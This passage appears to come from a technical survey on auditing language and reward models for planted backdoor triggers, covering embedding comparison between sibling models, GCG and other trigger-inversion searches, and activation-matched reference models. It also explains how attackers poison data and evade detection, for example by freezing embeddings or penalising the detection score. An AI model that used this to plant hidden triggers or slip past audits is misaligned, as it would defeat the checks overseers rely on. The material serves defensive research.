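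The difference between two siblings contains the marks of both their triggers, and TML needed a way to tell whose was whose. For a suspect $r$ and a sibling $s$, the team computed the distance for every token,

$$d_{rs}(t) = \lVert e_t^{\,r} - e_t^{\,s} \rVert_2$$

and kept the $k = 1000$ tokens with the largest distances. It did this against each of the four siblings and took the tokens that appeared in all four lists:

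$$\text{cand}(r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}k(r, s)$$

A token from the suspect's own trigger should rank highly in all four comparisons, while one from a sibling's trigger should rank highly only in the comparison with that sibling.

This left candidate pools of 33 to 62 tokens for four of the policies and 480 for the fifth. Four unrelated random lists of 1,000 tokens would almost never have a token in common (the expected overlap is 0.03), so even the smallest pool reflects some difference between that policy and the others. But no trigger was longer than 15 tokens, so many of the tokens in each pool can't have been part of the trigger. The pool of 480 suggests that the fifth policy differed from the others across much of its vocabulary, perhaps because it was trained differently. Rando and colleagues don't explain why this pool was so much larger.

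TML then searched the pool for five-token strings, the length that had given it the best results. The full vocabulary allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings of that length. A pool of 62 tokens allows 916 million, and the pool of 480 allows about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$, still far too many to test one by one. For two of the policies, TML could instead use the gradient search, which didn't need the pool.

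A trigger token that ranks 1,001st against one sibling drops out of the pool, even if it ranks first against the other three. Raising $k$ would keep it in, but would also let in many irrelevant tokens.

### Mitka's scores, word completion and ordering

Mitka averaged the distances instead of intersecting lists. Some pairs of models differ more than others across the whole vocabulary, and a plain average would give those pairs too much weight. He therefore converted the distances to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the mean. In symbols, the score of token $t$ for suspect $r$ is

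$$s_r(t) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{s \neq r} \frac{d_{rs}(t) - \mu_{rs}}{\sigma_{rs}}$$

where $\mu_{rs}$ and $\sigma_{rs}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between models $r$ and $s$. He scored only tokens made of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common symbols) and kept the highest.

Sometimes very few tokens stood out. For the policy whose trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" scored above Mitka's cut-off. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase and added them by hand. The guess was right, but it depended on the trigger being English and on the organisers' hint that some triggers were. TML's entry for the same policy contained "Global", so that token was probably in TML's pool even though it fell below Mitka's cut-off. Mitka also enlarged small pools by admitting about 1,000 of the top-scoring tokens,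 including some with unremarkable scores.

Mitka still had to put the tokens in order. Six tokens have 720 possible orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. Testing each order with the reward model requires having the policy answer many prompts and then scoring all the answers, so he used a method that takes less computation. He added a special token to the end of each sequence, ran the sequence through the models, and used the last layer's vector for that token to represent the whole sequence. He then ranked the orders by how much this vector differed between the suspect and its siblings, because the correct order should activate the backdoor, which only the suspect has learned.

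### A worked example

Suppose A, B and C are sibling policies. A's trigger contains the tokens "Vel" and "mor", B's contains "Quar" and C's contains "Thal". The word "harm" is common in all three training sets, and "table" is rare. The table gives invented distances between the models' embeddings, with A's distance from the base model in the last column.

| Token | A to B | A to C | B to C | A to base |
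|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vel | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| mor | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Quar | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Thal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| harm | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| table | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An auditor who could compare embeddings only with the base model would rank "harm" first, ahead of both trigger tokens. The token doesn't stand out in a comparison with the sibling models, because its embedding shifted in much the same way in all three models.

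To apply TML's method to A with $k = 3$, the auditor takes the three tokens with the largest distances in each of A's columns. These are "Quar", "Vel" and "mor" in the comparison with B, and "Thal", "Vel" and "mor" in the comparison with C. The intersection is "Vel" and "mor", which is A's trigger. The same steps give "Quar" for B and "Thal" for C.

Mitka's method gives A an average z-score of 1.01 for "Vel", 0.46 for "mor", 0.17 for "Thal", 0.14 for "Quar", −0.58 for "harm" and −1.21 for "table". A's trigger tokens score highest, but the siblings' trigger tokens don't score much lower than "mor". If the distance between A and C for "Thal" were 2.00 instead of 1.00, "Thal" would score 0.48 and "mor" would fall to 0.20, but TML's intersection would not change. With four siblings, as in the competition, a single large distance affects the average less.

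### Applying the comparison to a reward model

No published study appears to have tried either method on a backdoored reward model, so their use there is extrapolated from work on policies and classifiers. The calculation would be the same. The auditor would compute the distance between each token's embeddings in the suspect model and a reference model, then run a margin test on the tokens with the largest distances.

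The best reference would be a reward model trained from the same starting point as the suspect, on similar preference data without the poison. The ordinary shifts in its embeddings should resemble the suspect's, as those of the sibling models did in the competition. If the auditor has only the starting model, common words from the preference data will rank too high, and dividing by the logarithm of word frequency, as Zhang and colleagues did, should help. The starting model also has to be the one the reward model was trained from, which is often a policy that has already had some fine-tuning. In that case, comparing the reward model with the original base model would mix the shifts from both stages.

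The comparison should be easier for reward models because they don't predict the next token, so the training data can change a token's embedding only when that token appears in the input. If an embedding is identical in the suspect model and the starting model, its token was probably absent from the preference data, and the auditor can drop it from the pool. If the developer used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the embeddings of unused tokens will instead have shrunk by the same factor, which is easy to recognise.

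The trigger's own shift may be smaller than in a policy, however. When the trigger is in the prompt, it appears alongside both responses in a pair, and the gradient for one of its tokens is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = -\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\partial r(p + t, x_c)}{\partial e_t} - \frac{\partial r(p + t, x_r)}{\partial e_t}\right)$$

where $m$ is the reward margin on the poisoned pair. Any effect that the embedding has equally on both scores cancels. A response-side trigger appears in only one response, so nothing cancels and its embedding may move further. How much this matters is unclear, because Adam, the most common optimizer, scales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients and so partly compensates for small ones.

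An attacker may also poison far fewer examples than the competition's 10,500, which were a quarter of its 42,000 training examples. Rando and Tramèr's reward models had a partly working backdoor after 212 poisoned examples. A pool of candidate tokens that reliably contains the trigger with 10,500 poisoned examples may not contain it with 212.

If the comparison works, it would greatly reduce the amount of scoring. With a pool of 62 tokens, testing every three-token string on 50 pairs would take about 24 million scorings, slightly fewer than scanning Gemma's vocabulary one token at a time. A first experiment could use existing models. Rando and Tramèr released a poisoned LLaMA-2 7B reward model, and the competition's clean reward model was trained from the same base model on the same harmlessness data.

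### When the embeddings don't reveal the trigger

Comparing siblings fails if they all have the same trigger, because the embeddings of the trigger's tokens will have moved in the same way in every model. This could easily happen to a developer who trains several reward models on one poisoned dataset. TML's intersection fails if even one sibling has the same trigger. In the worked example, if B's trigger also contained "Vel", the distance between A and B for that token would be small, and the token would drop out of A's pool. Averaging over several siblings would lower the token's score but not necessarily remove it. Comparing with the starting model avoids the problem but lets words like "harm" back in.

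The models must also share a tokenizer. Otherwise, the same row in two embedding tables may represent different pieces of text. Even when the auditor matches rows by their text, models pretrained separately arrange their embeddings differently. Rando and colleagues thought a real auditor was unlikely to have several models as closely related as those in the competition, and they listed comparing models with different embedding tables as a problem for future research.

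Common words are hard to find this way because training on ordinary text also moves their embeddings. This may be why "ing" didn't stand out to Mitka. Triggers that consist of a style or a sentence structure are even harder to find. Jiang and colleagues tested one attack that rewrote text in a distinctive style, such as the Bible's, and another that used a fixed grammatical template. They counted conjunctions and punctuation marks as the trigger tokens for these attacks, and the embeddings of those tokens moved more on average than the clean ones. But an auditor who saw "when" and "if" near the top of a list would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

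Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by training small added matrices and usually leaves the embedding table unchanged. Every token's embedding distance from the starting model is then zero. These distances can't show whether the model is backdoored, because a backdoor doesn't depend on a shift in the embeddings. When Jiang and colleagues restored the original pretrained embeddings of the suspected trigger tokens in a classifier backdoored with a trigger sentence, the attack still succeeded 99.88% of the time.

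Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, narrowed the vocabulary by comparing next-token probabilities instead of embeddings. They gave a suspect policy and a clean one only a start-of-text marker, then kept the tokens whose probabilities differed most between the two. Some of their LLaMA-2 test models had been fine-tuned with LoRA. A reward model doesn't output next-token probabilities, so this filter can't be applied to one directly.

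Examining how fine-tuning changed other layers might work for reward models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this for small language models with frozen embeddings. It runs the trusted base model to find the typical input vector for each token at an early layer, multiplies that vector by the change in the layer's weights, and measures the length of the result. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

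Most of this signal has nothing to do with a backdoor. Token scores from two clean models fine-tuned from the same base had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore converts each token's score to a z-score using several clean fine-tunes, much as Mitka compared the suspect model with its siblings. In tests on three backdoors, the method identified a trigger token every time with this step and never without it. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, its top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. The poisoning rate was 12.5% and none of the models had more than half a billion parameters, so the method may work less well on a 7B reward model.

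An attacker who expects any of these comparisons can try to suppress the evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with a heavy weight-decay penalty on the trigger's embedding to make the shift harder to spot. After their full defence, which also mixes in pretrained weights and fine-tunes on clean data, the attack still succeeded 21.9% of the time on film reviews, compared with 14.2% without the penalty. Those figures measure how well the defence removed the backdoor, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the trigger still stood out.

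The method that uses other layers was more vulnerable. When the attacker added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed to identify a trigger token in either of the two designs tested, at any penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. An attacker who only needs to evade embedding comparison can more simply freeze the embedding table.

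## Searching for the trigger token by token

Even a small candidate pool leaves the auditor with many possible strings, and there may be no useful pool if the attacker froze the embedding table. In the most direct form of trigger inversion, the auditor instead starts from an arbitrary string, changes it one token at a time, and keeps the changes that lower the reward margins.

### The inversion objective

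For a prompt-side trigger, the auditor looks for the string of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$ that gives the lowest mean reward margin over $n$ clean pairs:

$$\min_{t \in V^k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(t), \qquad m_i(t) = r(p_i + t,\ x_{c,i}) - r(p_i + t,\ x_{r,i})$$

Minimising the plain mean of the margins may settle on a string that affects a few pairs enormously and flips hardly any, because lowering one pair's margin from −5 to −15 reduces the mean as much as moving ten pairs from +0.5 to −0.5. Minimising the mean of $\log(1 + e^{m_i(t)})$ is safer, because this quantity is close to zero once a margin is well below zero, so lowering the margin further barely reduces it. It is also the Bradley-Terry loss with the labels swapped, which training minimised on the attacker's poisoned examples by changing the weights while the trigger string stayed fixed. The auditor keeps the trained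 weights fixed and minimises the same loss by changing the string.

A response-side trigger needs a different objective. The string goes into the rejected response only, so the chosen response's score doesn't depend on it and drops out:

$$\max_{t \in V^k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(p_i,\ x_{r,i} + t)$$

The auditor therefore needs poor responses but no good ones to match them. Words of praise also raise scores, so an auditor with a clean reference reward model can subtract the string's effect on that model. If $\Delta_i(t)$ is the rise in the suspect's score for response $i$ when the string is added, and $\Delta^0_i(t)$ is the rise in the reference model's score, the search maximises the mean of $\Delta_i(t) - \alpha\,\Delta^0_i(t)$. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) uses an objective of this form, with $\alpha = 0.5$, on a model that encodes search queries. The suspect and reference models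 may score on different scales, so the auditor should first divide each model's scores by their standard deviation.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

A single search step that tested every possible substitution in a five-token string on 32 pairs would take 10.2 million scorings. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for jailbreaking chat models, uses gradients to choose a few hundred substitutions to test.

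The gradient has to pass through the embedding table, and looking up a row in a table is not differentiable. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, the lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, and multiplication is differentiable. One backward pass through the model therefore gives $g_j$, the gradient of the objective $L$ with respect to the embedding at position $j$. The estimated effect of replacing the current token $t_j$ with token $v$ is

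$$\Delta L_j(v) \approx (e_v - e_{t_j}) \cdot g_j$$

For a five-token string and LLaMA-2's vocabulary, one gradient computation gives 160,000 estimates. Here is the whole procedure, adapted to a prompt-side trigger in a reward model.

```
Input: clean pairs D, a fixed check set H, string length k,
       steps T, K = 256 tokens per position, B = 512 candidates

t    <- k starting tokens
best <- t
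repeat T times:
    S <- 32 pairs drawn from D
    compute the objective L(t) on S and its gradient g_j at each position j
    for each position j:
        C_j <- the K tokens v with the lowest e_v . g_j
    for b = 1 to B:
        t_b <- copy of t
        pick a random position j
        replace token j of t_b with a random token from C_j
    score every t_b on S
    t <- the t_b with the lowest L
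    if t has a lower L than best on H: best <- t
return best
```

Published settings vary. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) searches for 20-token strings over 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, while *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) uses 512 candidates. In *Talking Nonsense*, the search moves to the best new candidate even if it is worse than the current string. This can help the search escape a local optimum, but the last string may not be the best one, so the pseudocode saves the best separately.

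Suppose a reward model's trigger is "Vel" followed by "mor", and the current string, "Vel table", has a mean margin of 1.80. With invented two-number embeddings, let "table" be (0.2, 0.1) and "mor" be (−0.5, 0.3), and let the gradient of the mean margin at the second position be (1.5, −2.0). Replacing "table" with "mor" changes the embedding by (−0.7, 0.2), so the estimated change in the mean margin is −0.7 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−2.0) = −1.45.

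| Replacement for "table" | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated margin | Margin after exact scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quar | (−0.3, 0.9) | −2.35 | −0.55 | 1.60 |
| mor | (−0.5, 0.3) | −1.45 | 0.35 | −1.20 |
| harm | (0.1, 0.6) | −1.15 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Thal | (0.4, 0.2) | +0.10 | 1.90 | not tested |

The gradient describes only what happens very close to the current embedding. Replacing a token is a large jump, so the estimates can be badly wrong. Here "Quar" has the best estimate but hardly changes the margin. Scoring the top three candidates exactly reveals "mor", which completes the trigger.

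A step with 512 candidates and 32 pairs takes 512 × 32 × 2 = 32,768 scorings, because each pair has two responses. Computing the gradient adds less than 1% to the work. A run of 500 steps takes about 16 million scorings, about as many as five scans of LLaMA-2's whole vocabulary on 50 pairs. Each scoring takes much less computation when the trigger is at the very end of a response, because the model can reuse its computation for everything before the trigger. When the trigger is in the prompt, the model has to process both responses again for every candidate.

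The gradients may be unreliable. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses a reward model's gradients to suggest tokens while a policy generates text, warns that they can be noisy or semantically inconsistent. Exact scoring will reject a bad suggestion, but it can't recover a trigger token that the gradient ranked below the top 256.

### Why a reward model is easier to search than a policy

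In the SaTML competition, the objective was the reward for what the policy wrote after seeing the string. No gradient passes back through the policy's token-by-token choices. Rando and colleagues report that Cod, the third-placed team, therefore searched for strings that made the opening tokens of known harmful responses more likely. This substitute objective was differentiable and quicker to compute than generating and scoring full answers.

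Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe the same obstacle in the other half of the competition, where the task was to make Llama-2 chat models misbehave. They optimised the probability that the model would begin with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The model often produced the phrase and then refused, so optimising for the phrase did not reliably make the model misbehave.

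A reward model needs no substitute because the auditor already has both responses, their text stays fixed, and the margin is a differentiable function of the trigger's embeddings. Scoring a response also takes only one pass through the model, whereas a policy needs one pass for every token it writes. Christian and colleagues modified an existing GCG program to find responses that reward models score very high or very low, which showed that the method runs on these models. But none of their models had a known backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether GCG would find a planted trigger.

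The best evidence on token-by-token search comes from the half of the NeurIPS competition on planted triggers. The organisers trained language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to answer each of 1,000 secret prompts with one of 100 malicious strings, with ten prompts for each string. Teams knew the strings and had to find 800 of the prompts. Because the target text was fixed, the objective was differentiable, as it would be for a reward model.

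Straznickas and colleagues used GCG to make the models produce every malicious string, but no team found the planted prompts. Random text scored about 14 to 16% on the competition's measure of similarity to the true triggers, and no team scored above 17%. The organisers had trained the models to resist this kind of search, and many of the triggers were probably much longer than "SUDO". A trigger in that competition had to work only once, while a universal trigger in a reward model has to reverse many different pairs. This requirement should rule out many accidental solutions, which is a reason for some optimism about reward models, but this is an inference. Teams also had the original models from before the triggers were planted, but the competition did not test whether a search would wrongly flag a clean model.

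### Random and genetic search

TML, the winning SaTML team, mostly used random search, which needs no gradients. The team started with random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each replacement that lowered the reward. Searching the full vocabulary this way was very inefficient, so for three of the five policies TML drew replacements from the pools it had built by comparing embeddings.

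For the other two policies, TML used gradients to guide its random search. These policies tended to refuse harmful requests with nearly the same message each time, so the team computed which token changes would make that message less likely and searched only the 1,024 most promising tokens.

The strings from the candidate pools lowered the reward 91 to 98% as much as the planted triggers did (calculated from the published scores), and they contained recognisable pieces of those triggers, such as "L4bb" from "SpyL4bb". The gradient-guided strings had 66% of the planted trigger's effect on one policy and 123% on the other, but Rando and colleagues report that they shared no tokens with the real triggers, so they did not help recover what the attacker had planted. This may be partly due to the substitute objective, since there are many ways to prevent one particular refusal message.

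With a small pool of candidate tokens, searching for a reward model's trigger would not require gradients. A five-token string has only 305 possible one-token replacements from a pool of 62, and testing all of them on 32 pairs takes about 19,500 scorings, fewer than one step of GCG. This also works for an auditor who has the pool but can only obtain scores from the suspect model.

Cod used a genetic algorithm. In each round, it took the five best strings so far, cut and rejoined them at random points, swapped tokens between them, shuffled them, and ranked the results. It also ran GCG on some of the strings, which produced the largest improvements. Cod's strings strongly affected four of the policies, but on the fifth they lowered the average reward only from 1.8 to 0.3, while the planted trigger lowered it to −7.5. None of the strings contained more than a small fragment of the planted trigger.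 Combining strings makes most sense when they contain different parts of the trigger, and there is little sign in Cod's results that they did.

All five SaTML policies had backdoors, so the competition did not measure how often any of these searches would produce a convincing string from a clean model.

### Greedy growth from single tokens

Another way to search is to start with one token and add more. For each class, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, first removed about 3,000 tokens that an unpoisoned model already linked strongly to that class. They scored each remaining token as a trigger on its own and kept the best 20. They then added further tokens to each of these, tried every order, and again kept the best 20, stopping at three tokens. Their score combined the classifier's margin with a penalty for candidates whose activations resembled those of ordinary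 examples of the target class.

Li and colleagues tested ten small FLAN-T5 film-review classifiers, five clean and five poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked in the top five for every poisoned model. Three-token results are available for two of the models, and the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". They could separate all five poisoned models from the clean ones, but only on a plot of the same ten models and without a threshold set beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about false positives.

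The same group's later method, *CSO-LLM*, has been tested much more broadly, on four classifiers with up to 4 billion parameters. For each combination of trigger, task and poisoning method, the experimenters trained ten poisoned models. The trigger "Tell me seriously" has three tokens, so each batch of ten models has 30 trigger tokens to recover. The table shows how many of them each search recovered, as a range over eight conditions on Qwen3-0.6B with poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

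| Search | What it changes | Trigger tokens recovered, out of 30 | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy growth with the penalty | Whole tokens, scored exactly | 22 to 30 | 1,400 |
| Greedy growth without the penalty | Whole tokens, scored exactly | 0 to 9 | not reported |
| Universal adversarial triggers (UAT) | Whole tokens, chosen by gradient | 0 to 7 | 75 |
| PICCOLO | Embeddings | 0 to 4 | 60 |
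| Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) | Weighted mixtures of tokens | 0 to 3 | 8 |
| GBDA | Weighted mixtures of tokens | 0 | 20 |

UAT's poor result seems to come mostly from the objective rather than from its gradient estimate, which is the same kind GCG uses. Greedy growth scored every candidate exactly and still did almost as badly without the penalty. Without it, words like "effectively" and "beautifully" made better triggers than the real one, so any search that worked well would have found them.

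The penalty made just as much difference to false positives. Across eight combinations of model and task, greedy growth wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models with the penalty and 76 of 80 without it (totals from the published tables). With the penalty, it correctly flagged 60% to 100% of poisoned models.

These were all classifiers. The closest thing to a reward score in this line of work is response length, which is also a single number that a trigger can raise. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, poisoned 2% of the requests for brief summaries so that a trigger would make four chat models, with between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters, write long ones. For one model, a plain search for the longest responses ranked "Expanded" and "extensively" at the top and "seriously" 150th. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to seventh.

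| Trigger | Tokens recovered with the penalty | Tokens recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The search with the penalty wrongly flagged 13 of 80 clean models, compared with 66 of 80 without it. This suggests greedy growth can work when the objective is a number with no fixed target class. The 16% false positive rate is still high for an auditor who expects most models to be clean.

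Applying the penalty to reward models is not straightforward. For a response-side trigger, the natural version would penalise strings that move a rejected response's activations towards those of chosen responses. This should rank ordinary praise lower, but it would probably also hide a trigger such as the "GOOD!" that Shen and colleagues planted. *CSO-LLM* had this problem with classifiers, flagging all ten models whose trigger was "magnificent" but none of the ten whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent". For a prompt-side trigger, much of the effect of praise should cancel in the margin, so the auditor may not need the penalty. These predictions about reward models are inferences from the classifier results.

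Greedy growth also assumes that part of the trigger has some effect on its own. If a reward model responds only to the complete string, no single trigger token will stand out, and the first round will probably discard all of them.

Growing the trigger to three tokens while keeping the best 20 candidates takes as much work as 101 scans of the vocabulary, because every token has to be tried at every position in each candidate. For LLaMA-2 and 50 pairs, that is about 323 million scorings, or twenty GCG runs of 500 steps. Using a pool of 62 tokens instead of the full vocabulary reduces this to about 630,000 scorings.

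### Searching with vectors instead of tokens

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches for a patch of pixels that pushes images into a given class, repeats this for each class, and flags the model if one class gives a very unusual result. Ordinary gradient descent works here because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Because tokens can't change this way, several later methods let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens or any vector.

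The search then runs quickly, but its result usually matches no real token. PICCOLO, DBS and GBDA all work this way, and their recovery figures in the table above are close to zero. A vector search can still be useful for detection. A version of *CSO-LLM* that builds up a trigger from free vectors detected nearly as many backdoors and took 20 minutes per model instead of 1,400, but it can't identify the trigger.

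*Backdoor in the Loop* optimises a single vector for 120 steps, then measures how closely the tokens in each incoming query resemble that vector and treats the closest matches as suspicious. An auditor of a reward model could rank the vocabulary the same way and pass the nearest few hundred tokens to a discrete search, though this is untested.

### Proposals from a language model

A language model can suggest phrases that a token search would be unlikely to assemble. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to search for the triggers in poisoned BERT classifiers. They gave it training examples from the suspected target class and prompted it to describe a pattern in them. It then inserted that pattern into examples from other classes and used the classifier's losses to revise its description. In one case, it picked out "cf" in the first round and confirmed it by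 the third.

Unlike the other searches in this section, the method needs the poisoned training data. The poisoning rate was also high, at 20% in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues measured success by using the generated triggers to repair the classifier. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence, a biblical style and a grammatical template), repair lowered the attack's average success from 93.3% to 14.3%, a fall of 79 points, although the paper's abstract gives 76.2%. Repair sometimes harmed the classifier. On film reviews with the grammatical trigger, it lowered accuracy on clean text from 90.6% to 70.3%.

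There are no figures for how often the language model identified the right trigger, or for what it would output for a clean classifier. The second gap matters more, because a language model asked to find a pattern will nearly always produce one. The feedback does seem to help. On one dataset, removing it left the attack 8 to 71 points more successful after repair.

For a reward model, the auditor could show a language model preference pairs whose labels differ from a trusted model's, ask it for possible triggers, and test how each one changes the reward margins. This might be the most practical way to find a trigger such as angry wording. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a poisoned policy to propose its own trigger, but a reward model can't do this because it doesn't write text.

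### Choosing the settings

The auditor has to decide where the string goes before the search begins, and each position needs its own search. The end of the prompt is the obvious place to start for a prompt-side trigger, since Rando and Tramèr put theirs there. The start of the response is a reasonable first choice for a response-side trigger because Shen and colleagues used it.

Length is harder to choose, because GCG swaps tokens but never adds or removes them. Running the search at one, two, three, five and eight tokens would cover many plausible word or phrase triggers. If the string is too long, the auditor can shorten it by deleting each token in turn and checking whether the margins stay low. If it is too short, it may contain only part of the trigger, though Li and colleagues point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that part of a trigger can be enough to detect a backdoor. A search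 that can change the length needs to favour short strings. *From Poisoned to Aware* gives full credit to a one-token trigger and reduces the credit steadily to half at 20 tokens, then faster after that.

The search usually starts from a row of random tokens or placeholders such as asterisks. An auditor who has already scanned the vocabulary could start from the tokens that lowered the margins most. In the NeurIPS competition, Straznickas and colleagues often needed far fewer steps, sometimes only one to three, when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated string, though they couldn't fully explain why. They also cut the average time to force a given output from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning GCG's settings, so an auditor whose first run with the defaults fails has good reason to try other settings.

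The number of restarts needed depends on how often a single run succeeds. If that chance is 20%, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding the trigger at least once, and fourteen have a 96% chance. The auditor can estimate the single-run chance by planting their own trigger in copies of the suspect model and searching for it. *CSO-LLM* uses this approach to choose its penalty, fine-tuning ten copies with the trigger "nb cf" and ten on clean data. The estimate applies only to triggers similar to the planted one, so it helps to plant triggers of several lengths and at several poisoning rates.

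Restricting the vocabulary saves time but can exclude the trigger. *CSO-LLM* reduced Qwen3's 150,000 tokens to about 58,000 by keeping only English text, on the grounds that other scripts would look conspicuous. PICCOLO's token list left out "mb", so it could not recover that trigger. The auditor should also convert each promising token sequence to text and back to tokens. If the tokens change, an attacker who poisoned the data with ordinary text could not have planted that sequence.

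*CSO-LLM* stops adding tokens when the best score improves by less than 5%. For GCG, a sensible rule is to stop when the best string's score on the check set has not improved for about 100 steps. A 500-step run tests about 256,000 candidates, so the auditor should measure the final string's flip rate on new pairs, as in the second stage of a vocabulary scan.

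## Auditing without a matching clean model

Comparing embeddings, discounting words of praise and setting the threshold for a vocabulary scan all work best with a clean reference model. Few auditors have a good one, so most must choose between imperfect substitutes and methods that use no reference. Nearly all the evidence on both options comes from chat models.

### Which references are worth having

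The table ranks the possible references for a suspect reward model from most to least useful.

| Reference | What it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A clean twin, trained like the suspect but without the poison | Comparing embeddings, activations and scores; setting thresholds for false alarms | Almost never available |
| Siblings with different triggers | Comparing embeddings and activations; comparing scores on any string except the siblings' own triggers | Fails if the siblings share the suspect's trigger |
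| The base model | Comparing embeddings and activations | Has no scores, and the ordinary effects of training remain in the comparison |
| An unrelated public reward model | Comparing scores after rescaling; comparing activations after fitting a map between the models | Embeddings don't correspond, and honest models disagree |
| None | Testing margins against random strings; searching token by token | Nothing shows which results are normal |

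Training a matching clean model requires the preference data with the poisoned examples already removed. A developer who had such a model could use it instead of the suspect one, and would have little need for an audit.

Siblings are the second choice of reference because a backdoored reward model's scores are nearly as good a reference as a clean twin's on any string except its own trigger. When the siblings might share the suspect's trigger, the base model is safer. It is also usually the easiest to obtain, but a backdoor planted in the base model would be present in both the suspect and the base model, so comparing them might not reveal it.

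Auditors can still use unrelated public reward models to rule out strings that disturb reward models in general. If a string reverses the suspect's rankings but has little effect on those of several public models, the weakness is specific to the suspect, though it might be an accident of training rather than a backdoor.

### Building a reference by matching activations

An auditor can also try to turn a poor reference into a better one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a public model assumed to be clean and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy should learn how the suspect processes normal text without learning the backdoor. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the copy and the suspect still differ.

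Let $h_l^{s}(x)$ be the suspect's activation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ the activation of the copy with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the squared distance between them, summed over layers and averaged over the $N$ prompts in the training set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The experimenters kept the suspect model's weights fixed. Activations tend to grow in later layers, so they divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect model's activation to keep those layers from dominating the sum. They also matched the activations at every token instead of only the last one. They trained for a single pass over 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

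After training, each test prompt receives two anomaly scores, both computed at its last token:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2$$

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\theta}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert_2}\right)$$

The L2 score, $s_2$, measures the straight-line distance between two activations, while the cosine score measures only their difference in direction. If the copy's activation at some layer is (3, 4) and the suspect's is (6, 8), the L2 distance is 5 but the cosine distance is zero, because the vectors point in the same direction. The cosine score usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply, though not for every model.

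### The 518-group test

The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any model had a backdoor. But the experimenters specified a few groups for their closeness to a trigger, so the pool was not entirely independent of the backdoors. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each suspect's backdoor from 0 to 10.

The main measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards a ranking for placing relevant groups near the top. If $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the group in position $i$,

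$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

With one relevant group, the result is 1 if that group comes first, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0.15 if it comes hundredth. A random ranking averages about 0.14, and this average rises when more groups are relevant, so each result needs its own baseline. These are some of the results with the L2 score.

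| Suspect policy | Full ranking | Random ranking | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML policy 3 | 0.876 | 0.309 | 0.695 |
| SaTML policy 5 | 0.912 | 0.310 | 0.804 |
| Sleeper agent | 0.396 | 0.166 | 0.339 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users, anchor from the same family | 0.754 | 0.280 | 0.621 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users, anchor from another family | 0.437 | 0.280 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek 7B, tested for political censorship | 0.212 | 0.158 | 0.000 |

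The two SaTML policies come from the 2024 competition, and their scores are among the highest in the test. The top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. An auditor can conclude from this that something has changed how the policies handle harmful requests, but can't identify the string that activates the backdoor, because the planted triggers were arbitrary strings with no related prompts to find.

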